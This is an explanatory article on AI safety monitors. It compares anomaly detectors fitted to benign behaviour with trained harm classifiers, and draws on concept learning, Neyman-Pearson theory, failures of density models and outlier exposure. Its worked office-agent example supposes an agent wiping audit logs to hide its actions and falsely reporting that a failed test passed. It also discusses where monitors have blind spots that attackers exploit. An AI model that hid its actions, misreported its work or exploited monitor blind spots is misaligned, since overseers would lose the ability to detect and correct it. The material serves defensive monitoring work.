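# Monitors that model normal AI behaviour and monitors that learn to recognise harm

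## Two ways to build a monitor, and two ways to describe a class

A monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system, reads its inputs, outputs or actions, and flags anything that looks dangerous. Developers rely on monitors because nobody yet knows how to train a model that always behaves safely. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that researchers spent years trying to make language models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and that the most promising defences today monitor the model instead of changing it.

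A developer can build a monitor in two ways. One is to gather examples of harmless behaviour, fit a description to them and flag whatever departs from it. The other is to gather examples of harm as well and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Either may do well on behaviour that resembles the examples. Their results differ on harms that nobody foresaw and on harmless requests of a kind that nobody collected, and an attacker who studies a monitor will look for cases its examples don't cover.

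By the early 1980s, researchers writing programs to learn concepts from examples had named the two kinds of description involved in this choice, and the names still apply.

### From a score to an alarm

Some monitors read the text of the user's prompt and the model's reply. Others read the log of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail program or a command line. One task from start to finish is called a run. A third kind of monitor reads activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally. In each case, the monitor turns its input x into a single number, S(x), and raises an alarm when S(x) is above a threshold t that the developers choose. How to respond to an alarm, for example by blocking the reply or having a person review the run, is a separate decision.

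Suppose a monitor gives each run a whole-number score from 1 to 4, and its developers test it on 20 runs they know are harmful and 100 they know are benign. The last two columns below show the results if the alarm goes off at the score in that row or higher.

| Score | Harmful runs | Benign runs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 85% | 5% |
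| 2 | 2 | 15 | 95% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. If the monitor flags only scores of 4, it catches 12 of 20 harmful runs and wrongly flags one benign case in a hundred. If it also flags scores of 3, it catches five more harmful runs but raises four more false alarms.

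Both figures change with the threshold, so researchers also report measures that do not depend on one developer's choice of threshold. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful cases. In this example, that threshold catches 19 of the 20 harmful runs, and the false positive rate is 20%. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor fitted only to safe text, treats FPR@95 as particularly important for safety because it shows how many false alarms a developer must accept to get high recall.

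The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with a tie counting as half. Chance performance gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs of a harmful and a benign case. The harmful case scores higher in 1,823 of them and ties in 142, so the AUROC is (1,823 + 71) / 2,000, or about 0.95.

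This monitor has a high AUROC, 0.95, but misses two in five harmful runs at a threshold that allows only one false alarm per hundred benign runs. This can happen because AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks runs across all thresholds, including those nobody would use.

Feng and colleagues first fix the false positive rate by setting t so that only 1% of safe conversations score above it, and then measure recall on each collection of harmful ones. The safe conversations used to set t come from the same source as the training data. A monitor can therefore have a 1% false positive rate on familiar benign material and still flag a great deal of harmless material that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike its training data.

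### What each design needs, and what its score means

An anomaly detector is a monitor that developers fit only to benign examples, and it flags whatever departs from them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and formalises that concept as the probability distribution of normal behaviour in the task at hand. Developers have only a sample from this distribution, so they need a way to measure how far a new case lies from the sample.

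Feng and colleagues use two such measures. The first is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They further train a language model on whole safe conversations, then have it predict new conversations one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model gave every token that came next a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. A high perplexity means that the text is unusual to the model.

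The second measure is the Mahalanobis distance, and it works on activations. Each safe conversation gives a list of numbers from the network's last hidden layer, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. The points form a cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the cloud spreads in each direction. The distance of a new point x from the cloud is

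D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how much the benign points vary in each direction. Suppose they vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A new point 5 units from the mean along the first direction has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary. A point 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5, far outside anything in the sample.

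A harm classifier is a monitor that developers train on labelled harmful and benign examples to tell them apart. A guard model is a harm classifier made by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Feng and colleagues build theirs by adding an output for "safe" or "unsafe" to a pretrained model and training it on labelled conversations, so that its score is a probability that a conversation is unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that developers train on a model's activations.

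Feng and colleagues describe the difference as one between two questions. Developers use a guard model to answer "is this safe?" and a detector of unfamiliar material to answer "is this something I've seen before?" Only the first question is about harm, so a developer who uses the detector as a safety alarm has to assume that harmful behaviour looks different from the benign sample and that benign behaviour will continue to look like it. The developer of a harm classifier has to assume that whatever distinguished known harms from benign cases will also distinguish new ones. Either assumption can fail, and most of the evidence on monitors concerns when this happens.

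The two kinds of monitor also differ in practice. Developers can fit an anomaly detector and set its threshold without any harmful examples, and need them only to measure its recall. Developers of harm classifiers need them for training as well as testing.

### Characteristic and discriminant descriptions

Thomas Dietterich and Ryszard Michalski drew the older distinction in *A Comparative Review of Selected Methods for Learning from Examples* (1983), a survey of programs that produced symbolic descriptions of a class from examples of it. A characteristic description states what is true of all members of a class in order to distinguish them from everything else. Their example is a description that would distinguish any table from all things that are not tables. A discriminant description states only the properties that distinguish members of a class from members of a fixed set of other classes.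 If the only alternatives were chairs and lamps, a good discriminant description of a table could leave out most of the properties that make it a table.

They also note that a characteristic description is an extreme case of a discriminant one, in which the class must be distinguished from infinitely many alternatives. The two therefore differ only in degree. A description tends to need more detail with each further class it must exclude, and one that excluded every possible alternative would be characteristic. Probability theory makes a similar distinction between modelling how the members of a class vary and modelling only the boundary between classes.

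Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, show both kinds of description for the same set of computer hard drives. A program sorted 24 drives from a magazine's buying guide into three classes and wrote a characteristic rule for each class. The rule for Class 1 has five conditions: the maker offers toll-free support, the drive meets the US communications regulator's Class B standard, it has no encryption, and its connector and guarantee fall within certain values. A second program then wrote discriminant rules for the same classes. Its rule for Class 1 has one condition, toll-free support. Drives without toll-free support go into Class 2 if they have a five-year warranty and Class 3 if they don't.

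Both sets of rules sort all 24 drives in the same way, so checking them against those drives cannot show which set is better. They differ on drives that the programs were not given. The discriminant rules cover much more of the space of possible drives and leave little of it unassigned. For example, a drive with toll-free support and encryption matches no characteristic rule, but the discriminant rule puts it in Class 1.

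The two kinds of rule differ in coverage because of how the program learns them from the same examples. It makes a characteristic rule as specific as possible while still covering every positive example, and a discriminant rule as general as possible without covering any negative example.

Davidsson (1995), in *Learning characteristic decision trees*, addressed the problem this causes when a new case belongs to none of the known classes. A decision tree is a sequence of tests that ends in a class, and standard methods for learning one produce a discriminant description. Such a tree assigns an object of an unknown category to one of the known classes anyway. Davidsson therefore stored, at each end point of the tree, a lower and an upper limit for every feature of the training examples that reached it, and rejected as novel anything outside the limits. This adds a simple anomaly detector to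 the classifier. In *Integrating Models of Discrimination and Characterization for Learning from Examples* (1997), he argued for this arrangement in general, because in most real applications some categories are missing from the training set. He proposed first discriminating between the known classes, then characterising each of them against everything else.

### An office agent, described both ways

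The same definitions apply to a monitor. For example, an agent might do clerical work in a company, with a log that records the tool, data and destination of each run. The developers have five labelled runs.

| Run | Tool | Data | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email | calendar | inside the company | benign |
| 2 | email | project files | inside the company | benign |
| 3 | file search | project files | inside the company | benign |
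| 4 | email | customer records | outside | harmful |
| 5 | web upload | customer records | outside | harmful |

A characteristic description of the benign runs lists everything they have in common: the tool is email or file search, the data are the calendar or project files, and the destination is inside the company. An anomaly detector that flags any run outside this description needs only runs 1 to 3.

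A discriminant description needs all five runs and is much shorter. Either "the destination is inside the company" or "the data are not customer records" is enough, because each separates the labelled runs perfectly. Nothing in the table favours one over the other. A harm classifier trained on these runs will learn one of these descriptions or some blend of the two, and which it learns will depend more on the training method than on harm.

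Suppose the agent could use five tools, access five types of data and send its results to two destinations, which makes 50 combinations. The characteristic description accepts 4 of them as benign, "inside the company" accepts 25, and "not customer records" accepts 40.

Now two new runs arrive. In the first, the agent uses the command line to wipe the audit logs on a company server so that nobody can see what it did earlier. In the second, it puts the canteen menu into a spreadsheet for the staff. The characteristic description correctly raises an alarm over the first run, because neither the tool nor the data match the description, but it also raises a false alarm over the second. The two discriminant descriptions accept both runs, because the destination is inside the company and no customer records are involved, which is correct for the menu but wrong for the audit logs.

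A graded score can sometimes help when the rules describing a class are too strict. *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* (Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh, 2024) gives a small example, in which rules are learned to tell three European countries from three South American ones. A rule that uses only land area fits all six but, when applied to new countries, places Germany in South America and Uruguay in Europe. Longer rules that also use median age and carbon emissions per head are so strict that none of four new countries satisfies either of them. But if each new country is assigned to the rule whose conditions it comes closest to meeting, all four are placed on the right continent.

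Counting failed conditions does not fix the office monitor. The log-wiping run and the canteen run each fail two of the three, so they get the same score and no threshold can separate them. Beck and colleagues had a description of each continent, so a country that fitted neither could still be nearer to one of them. An anomaly detector has only a description of the benign sample, so it can measure how far a run is from that sample but not whether the difference is harmful.

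The two designs also share a blind spot. Suppose the agent emails a colleague the project files with a note falsely saying that a failed test passed. The tool, the data and the destination are the same as in run 2, so no description based on those three attributes can flag this run without also flagging run 2. To catch it, the developers would have to record something else about each run.

### Near misses

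Dietterich and Michalski thought that characteristic descriptions should draw on counterexamples as well as positive examples, because counterexamples help to mark the boundary of a class. They observed that the most useful counterexamples are those that only just fail to belong. Patrick Winston, who wrote an early program for learning concepts from examples, called these near misses.

In the office example, a near miss would be a sixth run in which the agent emails project files to a competitor. It differs from run 2 only in the destination. Adding it to the harmful examples would break the tie between the two discriminant descriptions, because "the data are not customer records" would now let a known harm through. Adding fifty more thefts of customer records by outside upload would not break the tie.

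Near misses are hard to find among thousands of counterexamples when the correct description of the class has yet to be learned. Gemello and Mana (1989), in *An Integrated Characterization and Discrimination Scheme to Improve Learning Efficiency in Large Data Sets*, proposed a working definition. Their program first makes a rough characteristic description from the positive examples alone. It treats any counterexample that this description wrongly covers as a near miss, then refines the description against the near misses and ignores the other counterexamples. In a task with 198 examples of 18 printed letters, this cut the computing effort by a factor of 3.3.

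For the office agent, a rough description might mention only the tool and the data. It already excludes runs 4 and 5, which involve neither the calendar nor project files, but it wrongly covers the email to the competitor. That run alone makes the program add the destination. The result so far is the full characteristic description from before, which would still catch the wiping of the audit logs.

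Gemello and Mana's last step, however, is to simplify the description by dropping some of the conditions that characterise the class but don't help to discriminate it from others. Dropping all such conditions here would leave only "the destination is inside the company", and the log-wiping run would pass again. The simplification makes sense for quickly sorting printed letters and the like into known classes, as they wanted to do. But a monitor needs the conditions that look redundant on known harms, because no others would detect a new kind of harm.

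If the developers later learn about the log-wiping run and add it to the harmful examples, the discriminant description has to grow to "the destination is inside the company and the tool is not the command line". The next unforeseen harm will add another condition. Each condition makes the description less permissive and moves it along Dietterich and Michalski's scale towards the characteristic description. Roughly the same thing happens when a company retrains a harm classifier after each incident.

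### Harm can have a characteristic description too

So far the characteristic description has always been of benign behaviour, but the definition doesn't require that. The developers could instead describe what runs 4 and 5 have in common: the tool is email or web upload, the data are customer records, and the destination is outside. A monitor that raises an alarm when a run matches this description works like a list of attack signatures in network security. The table compares three descriptions, all made from the original five runs, on three new runs.

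| Basis of the alarm | Agent wipes audit logs (harmful) | Agent emails project files to a competitor (harmful) | Agent tabulates canteen menu (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run does not match the characteristic description of benign runs | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Run falls on the harmful side of "inside the company" | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Run matches the characteristic description of harmful runs | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

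The middle row catches a harm that the bottom row misses, because a boundary extends past the examples on both sides, whereas a signature fits closely around the harms already on file. (With the other discriminant description, "not customer records", the middle row would have missed it as well. Luck plays a part in how a boundary extends.)

A developer chooses which class to describe and which kind of description to give it, and writing on AI safety often treats these two choices as one. Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, contrast their method, which models safe text, with specialised classifiers whose makers must keep expanding their "catalogs of harmful patterns". A catalogue is a characteristic description of harm, but the guard models with which they compare their method are trained boundaries, and may flag things that appear in no catalogue. When a characteristic model of benign text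 beats a harm classifier, the two differ both in which class they describe and in how they describe it, so the score alone does not show which difference mattered.

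## What probability theory says about the choice

If a developer knew exactly how common every possible run was in benign behaviour and in harmful behaviour, they could use probability theory to work out which runs the best monitor would flag. No developer knows this much, but the answer shows what each design leaves out and what its developers have to assume instead.

### The best test at a fixed false positive rate

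Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied how to decide between two hypotheses about the origin of an observation. For a monitor, the hypotheses are that a run is benign and that it is harmful. A false positive rejects the first hypothesis when it is true, and a miss accepts it when it is false. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between these errors to the investigator, comparing it to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Once the false positive rate is fixed, mathematics can show which runs the monitor should flag to miss as few harmful ones as possible.

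The answer is to flag x whenever

p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign) > k.

Here p(x | benign) is the probability of x in benign behaviour, or its probability density if x is continuous, and p(x | harmful) is the same for harmful behaviour. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The developers choose k to give the false positive rate they can accept.

Suppose the developers of an office agent will accept a false positive rate of at most 1%. Suppose also that emails of customer records to outside addresses make up 1% of the agent's benign runs and 60% of its harmful ones. Command-line work on project files makes up 0.5% and 5%, and web uploads of the calendar 0.5% and 1%. The developers can flag the emails and catch 60% of harmful runs, or flag the other two kinds of run and catch 6%. The likelihood ratios are 60, 10 and 2, so under the likelihood-ratio rule they would flag the emails. A monitor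 that flagged whatever was rarest in benign runs would flag the other two kinds instead.

Any other rule with the same budget must drop some runs that this rule flags and add others that it doesn't. The dropped and added runs contain the same share of benign behaviour. But every dropped run has a ratio above k, and every added run has a ratio of k or less, so the other rule catches fewer harmful runs.

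A harm classifier estimates this ratio indirectly. If a share π of its training examples are harmful, and r is the likelihood ratio of x, the probability that x is harmful is πr / (πr + 1 − π). This rises with r, so a threshold on the probability flags the same runs as some threshold on the ratio. Developers usually train on a much larger share of harmful examples than a deployed system produces, which makes the probabilities too high but doesn't change how the runs are ranked. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a harm classifier is therefore the best possible monitor for harms that follow the same distribution as its training examples.

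The best region to flag can depend on the alternative. Neyman and Pearson drew a diagram showing a hypothesis to test and two alternatives as clusters of points in different parts of a plane, and the best region for one alternative was not the best for the other. In some problems a single family of regions is best against every alternative, so the investigator doesn't need to know how probable each one is. There is no guarantee that such a family exists when the alternatives are harms nobody has foreseen.

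### What an anomaly detector implies about harm

An anomaly detector uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and flags x when p(x | benign) is low enough. This agrees with the best rule if the numerator is constant, meaning that harm is equally likely to appear anywhere in the feature space.

Uniform harm is the simplest case in which the detector is optimal. The two rules also agree if the likelihood ratio always rises as the benign density falls. This happens, for example, if benign and harmful behaviour both have bell-shaped distributions with the same average, but harmful behaviour has twice the spread in every direction. The rules disagree when harm is concentrated in particular regions, as known harms usually are.

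Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the assumption explicit by defining anomalies in terms of a reference distribution μ over the feature space and a level ρ, both of which the developers must supply. A point x is anomalous if h(x), the density of the data relative to μ, is ρ or less. For example, h(x) = 2 means that x is twice as common in the data as under μ. Several popular methods, including mixtures of Gaussians and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, which leaves developers only ρ to choose.

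They also proved that finding anomalies in this sense is equivalent to a classification problem. The developers label their real sample as normal, draw a second sample from μ and label it as anomalous. They weight the two samples by 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ) and train a classifier to separate them. If ρ is 1/2, for instance, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability that x is normal is

(2/3)h(x) / ((2/3)h(x) + 1/3),

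which is above one half exactly when h(x) is above 1/2. The classifier's ideal boundary is the edge of the region that the anomaly detector accepts.

An anomaly detector is therefore equivalent to a harm classifier trained on invented harms, distributed over the feature space according to μ. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Dietterich and Michalski's remark that a characteristic description is a discriminant description with infinitely many alternatives. In practice, the developers of a harm classifier use harms they have collected, while the developers of an anomaly detector guess where other harms might be, often without noticing that they are guessing.

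### Two clusters

A small example shows how large the drawback of each choice is. Suppose a monitor records two features of every run, x₁ and x₂. Benign runs cluster around (0, 0) and known harms cluster around (3, 0). In both clusters, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 3x₁ − 4.5. It does not depend on the second feature, which has the same distribution in both clusters. The ideal harm classifier therefore flags runs with a large x₁, and a false positive rate of 1% puts its threshold at x₁ = 2.33. The anomaly detector flags runs far from (0, 0) in any direction. The share of benign runs farther than r from that point is exp(−r²/2), so the same false positive rate puts the detector's threshold at a distance of 3.03.

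The classifier then catches 75% of known harm and the detector 55%. The detector does worse because most of its allowed false alarms fall in directions where there are no known harms.

Now a new cluster of runs appears around (0, 4), again with a standard deviation of 1. The table adds two monitors for comparison. One is the best test against the new cluster alone. The other raises an alarm if either the classifier or the detector does, with each set to a false positive rate of 0.5%.

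| Monitor | Share of known harm flagged | Share of new cluster flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier: x₁ above 2.33 | 75% | 1% |
| Anomaly detector: distance above 3.03 | 55% | 87% |
| Best test for the new cluster: x₂ above 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Either of the first two, at half the budget each | 67% | 81% |

The classifier flags the new cluster no more often than it flags benign runs. If it was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign runs, it gives a run at (0, 4) a 1.1% probability of being harmful. It gives a run at (0, 40) the same probability, though neither class contained anything like it. A confident benign score can mean that a run resembles the benign examples, or only that it lies on their side of the boundary.

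The detector's 87% flag rate on the new runs is harder to judge, because we don't yet know whether those runs are harmful. It is excellent recall if they are, but a terrible false positive rate if they are a new kind of harmless work. If such work grew to 5% of benign traffic, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 5%. As with the log-wiping and canteen runs, no choice of threshold would separate the two cases.

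The combined monitor looks like a good trade, since it flags 8 percentage points less of the known harm but 80 points more of the new cluster. However, it would still flag most of the new cluster if that cluster turned out to be harmless. It also works well partly because there are only two features, which leaves few directions to watch.

If the developers add more features that vary in the same way in all three clusters, the ideal classifier ignores them and still catches 75% of known harm. The detector has to move its threshold outwards, because random variation in the extra features moves benign runs further from the centre. With 10 features in total, the share of runs it flags falls to 26% for known harm and 58% for the new cluster. With 100 features, it falls to about 5% and 11%. An anomaly detector that covers many features is therefore poor at detecting any particular harm, unless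 the harm changes many of those features or changes a few of them by a lot.

### Different features, different anomalies

Developers can reduce this loss by choosing features in which harm stands out. The choice of features also determines which runs count as rare.

Suppose the office agent's monitor records only how many megabytes each run sends, and that benign amounts have the density exp(−x), with an average of 1 megabyte. This density is highest at zero and falls as the amount grows, so a detector that flags low-density runs at a 1% false positive rate flags every run that sends more than 4.6 megabytes. Another developer records the logarithm of the same number, from which the original can be recovered exactly. On that scale the density is x·exp(−x), which is highest at 1 megabyte and low for very small amounts. At the same false positive rate, this detector flags runs that send less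 than about 9 kilobytes or more than 6.6 megabytes. A run that sends 5 megabytes therefore sets off only the first detector, and a run that sends 5 kilobytes sets off only the second.

The extra factor comes from the rule for changing variables. If a function f turns the old features into new ones, the new density is the old density divided by how much f stretches the space around each point, because stretching a region spreads out its points. This factor cancels in the likelihood ratio, since f stretches the space around a given point by the same amount for harmful and benign runs, so the ratio doesn't change.

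Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that a change of features can distort a detector almost without limit, even if the developers know the benign density exactly. Some reversible changes make the density the same everywhere, so that no point looks unusual. Changing a single feature can also give the points almost any ranking. With two or more features, a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

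They illustrate the problem with an image made of random pixels. Most of the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a certain dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels all have nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a range of shades a thousand times larger in volume, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

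Text and logs raise a similar difficulty even though they don't vary continuously, because someone has to decide which items count as the same. If 60% of benign runs use file search and 40% use email, email is the rarer tool. If the log instead splits file search into six tools, each used in 10% of runs, email becomes the most common. Le Lan and Dinh give the division of text into tokens as an example of such a choice in language modelling.

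The Mahalanobis distance stays the same if a developer rescales the features or replaces them with sums and differences, because the covariance matrix Σ changes to compensate. It can change if the developer applies a nonlinear transformation, such as taking logarithms. Detectors fitted to successive layers of a neural network can therefore rank the same runs differently, even if no information is lost between the layers.

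These theorems prove that features can make a density threshold fail, but not how often the features that developers actually use will do so. Developers rarely choose features with the aim of making their own monitor fail, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that features usually come from systems designed without anomalies in mind, such as cameras tuned to certain skin tones. They also cite a concurrent analysis that attributes failures to poor density estimates. It assumes that anomalies lie entirely outside the range of normal data, so a perfect density model would give them a density of zero. Which account fits better depends on whether harmful runs ever look like something a benign run could have produced, as they plainly do when the agent emails a colleague a false note about a test.

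### Why density models rate foreign data as likely

Experiments had already found that density models failed on ordinary images, even when nobody was trying to fool them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then gave it pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, which to a person look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs.

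The results are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value in an image. A lower figure means the model gives the image a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model needed about 3,300 fewer bits for a typical picture of a house number than for a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. A monitor that flagged low densities would therefore have flagged the photographs before the house numbers.

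The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with models trained on faces and on a much larger collection of photographs. Two other types of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers instead did not give the photographs a higher density.

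Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The two collections have roughly the same average colour values, but the house numbers vary less around that average, so they are closer than most photographs to the middle of the data, where a density model puts its highest densities. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by making images greyer, which moves every colour value towards the middle of its range, and the densities rose as predicted. Images of a single flat colour got the highest densities of all, at 0.589 bits. The mathematical part of the explanation relies on an approximation they call crude and covers only a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted the results for several pairs of collections.

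A model can rate new data as more typical than the data it learned from, because in a space of many dimensions, hardly any data lie near the middle. If benign runs have 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the average. But 99% of the runs are between 8.2 and 11.8 units away from it, because small deviations in a hundred features add up. A run that is exactly average in every feature would be very unusual, yet a detector that flags only low densities would rate it as the most normal run possible.

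One fix is a typicality test, which flags a new case if its density is far above or far below the average for benign cases. It would catch the perfectly average run, but Le Lan and Dinh showed that its results depend on the choice of features, just as a plain threshold's do.

Perplexity is also computed from the probability a model assigns to data, so a harmful reply in bland, predictable prose could have a lower perplexity than ordinary conversation. Nalisnick and colleagues thought their models had learned the low-level statistics of the images more than their content. They tested small image models in 2018, so their figures are weak evidence about today's language models, and the evidence from AI conversations comes from later work. Their results do show that a model can describe its training data well without giving other data a low density.

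### Training with outliers

If an anomaly detector amounts to a classifier trained on invented harms, developers might do better to choose those harms more carefully. For example, a uniform distribution is an implausible guess at what harmful images look like, because almost every image drawn from it looks like television static.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real data instead. They started from a simple detector. A neural network trained to sort images into classes gives each class a probability, and its highest probability tends to be lower for images unlike its training data. They then trained the network further on a large and varied collection of outliers, which included none of the data they would test on, and rewarded it for giving every class the same probability on them. In symbols, the network minimises

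(loss on familiar data) + λ × (loss on outliers),

where the second loss is smallest when the probabilities are equal. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the outliers were small photographs from the web. The false positive rate at a threshold that caught 95% of foreign images (FPR@95) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several test collections. For a network that classified 200 kinds of object, it fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. For text, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia, and the threshold caught 90% of foreign text. The false positive rate fell from 43.5% to 0.8% for a network that classified questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one that classified film reviews.

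These gains carried over to data quite unlike the outliers. A network that read house numbers became better at detecting emojis, although its outliers were photographs of natural scenes and objects. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the web photographs was enough. But when they made outliers by adding noise to images, the network quickly memorised the look of the noise and detected new kinds of foreign data no better than before.

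Training with outliers also reduced the problem with density models. Hendrycks and colleagues independently found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They corrected for this by penalising the model during training when it did not rank familiar images above outliers. After this training, the model's score partly separates normal data from the outliers, rather than only describing normal data.

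These experiments count detecting any foreign image or text as a success, although none of it is harmful. A safety monitor that improves on this test gets better at recognising unfamiliar material, so it will also flag harmless new material more reliably. In the two-cluster example, outliers scattered around the plane would help the monitor flag the cluster at (0, 4) whatever it contained.

Later theory supports the general approach but shows that it still requires assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios between two densities a promising basis for anomaly detection because a change of features doesn't affect them, but developers must still state explicitly how they expect anomalies to be distributed. A concurrent analysis they cite proves that no test can do better than chance at detecting outliers if nothing is assumed about them, so a detector that works on new harms does so because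 its developers guessed something about them correctly.

### Modelling both classes

In a third design, developers fit one density model to the benign examples and another to the harmful examples, then use both models to compute the likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this a generative classifier because each model could generate new examples of its class. A classifier that learns only the boundary between the two classes is called discriminative.

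A generative classifier fits every feature of every example, so it can find the boundary from few examples if its models have the right form. If the form is wrong, collecting more examples won't remove the resulting error. A discriminative classifier makes fewer assumptions about how each class varies, and tends to do better when data are plentiful. In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared a simple classifier of each kind, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Generative classifiers of that period had known advantages in learning, but the available density models were too weak for images or long texts.

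Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tried again with modern models in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, very few of the blond people are men. A network trained to recognise blond hair therefore learns to use sex as a clue, and makes more mistakes on blond men. The office agent's harm classifier had the same problem when the feature "the data are not customer records" separated its five examples perfectly.

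For images, Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, given its class. To classify a new picture, they added noise to it many times and chose the class for which the model removed the noise most accurately. For text, they trained a language model on texts that each began with a marker for their class. To classify a new text, they compared its perplexity after each marker and chose the marker after which the model predicted the text best.

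They tested both on five standard benchmarks and trained every model from scratch. The "hard" columns in the table give accuracy on the group of examples the model classifies least accurately, on data from a new source, or on both at once. The "best rival" is whichever discriminative method was most accurate on those cases, and the methods compared include three designed to counter shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Standard classifier, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Standard classifier, hard | Best rival, hard | Generative, hard |
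|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on the hard cases in all five datasets, though on CelebA it led the best rival by only half a percentage point. The trade-off was less favourable on CivilComments, whose task is the closest of the five to a safety monitor's. There the generative classifier scored 8 points higher than the standard one on the worst-served group but almost 11 points lower on familiar data. A company that screens mostly familiar comments might well prefer the standard classifier.

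Generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts because they have to predict the whole input, so they must also learn features besides the shortcut. Once a discriminative classifier can sort most of its training examples by a shortcut, its errors on them are close to zero and it has little left to learn from them. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example changed the model during training. For the majority of examples, the effect soon faded in the discriminative classifier but not in the generative one.

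They also tested two other explanations. The first was that learning to predict text gives a model better features, however it uses the class. They trained a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label, and its accuracy on the worst-served group stayed at about 35%, against 61.4% for the generative classifier. The second was model size, which wasn't responsible either. The standard classifier for CivilComments was larger than the generative one, and making the image classifiers larger didn't improve them on Waterbirds.

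Li and colleagues used a simulation to show when the advantage disappears. Their data had one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time and about a thousand features of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian to each class, gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples. Logistic regression still gave it substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and hard cases. It gives the most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently, which helps only if those features are the ones that matter. Li and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general, and they say their classifiers, above all the diffusion models, require too much computation to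 be practical for now.

A generative classifier still needs examples of harm, because its second model is fitted to them. The benchmarks also test something narrower than unforeseen harm. A blond man is an unusual combination of features that were all in the training data, and the correct answer is still one of the known classes. The cluster at (0, 4) belongs to neither class. If the developers fit a Gaussian with the same spread to each of the two original clusters, comparing the two Gaussians again gives 3x₁ − 4.5, and the generative classifier flags 1% of the new runs, the same as the discriminative one.

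The generative classifier does keep some information that the discriminative classifier discards. The new runs have a low density under both models, so the developers could add a rule to flag any run that fits neither description, much as Davidsson did with his decision trees. The choice of features and the behaviour of density models would affect that rule as they affect any other anomaly detector.

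## Intrusion detection: the same choice in computer security

Computer security teams have been able to choose between the two designs since the 1980s, so their experience shows which one people use in practice. Their monitors, called intrusion detection systems, look for break-ins and for abuse by people with legitimate access. A network monitor reads the traffic between computers, and a host monitor reads a single computer's records of its users and programs.

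### Profiles and signatures

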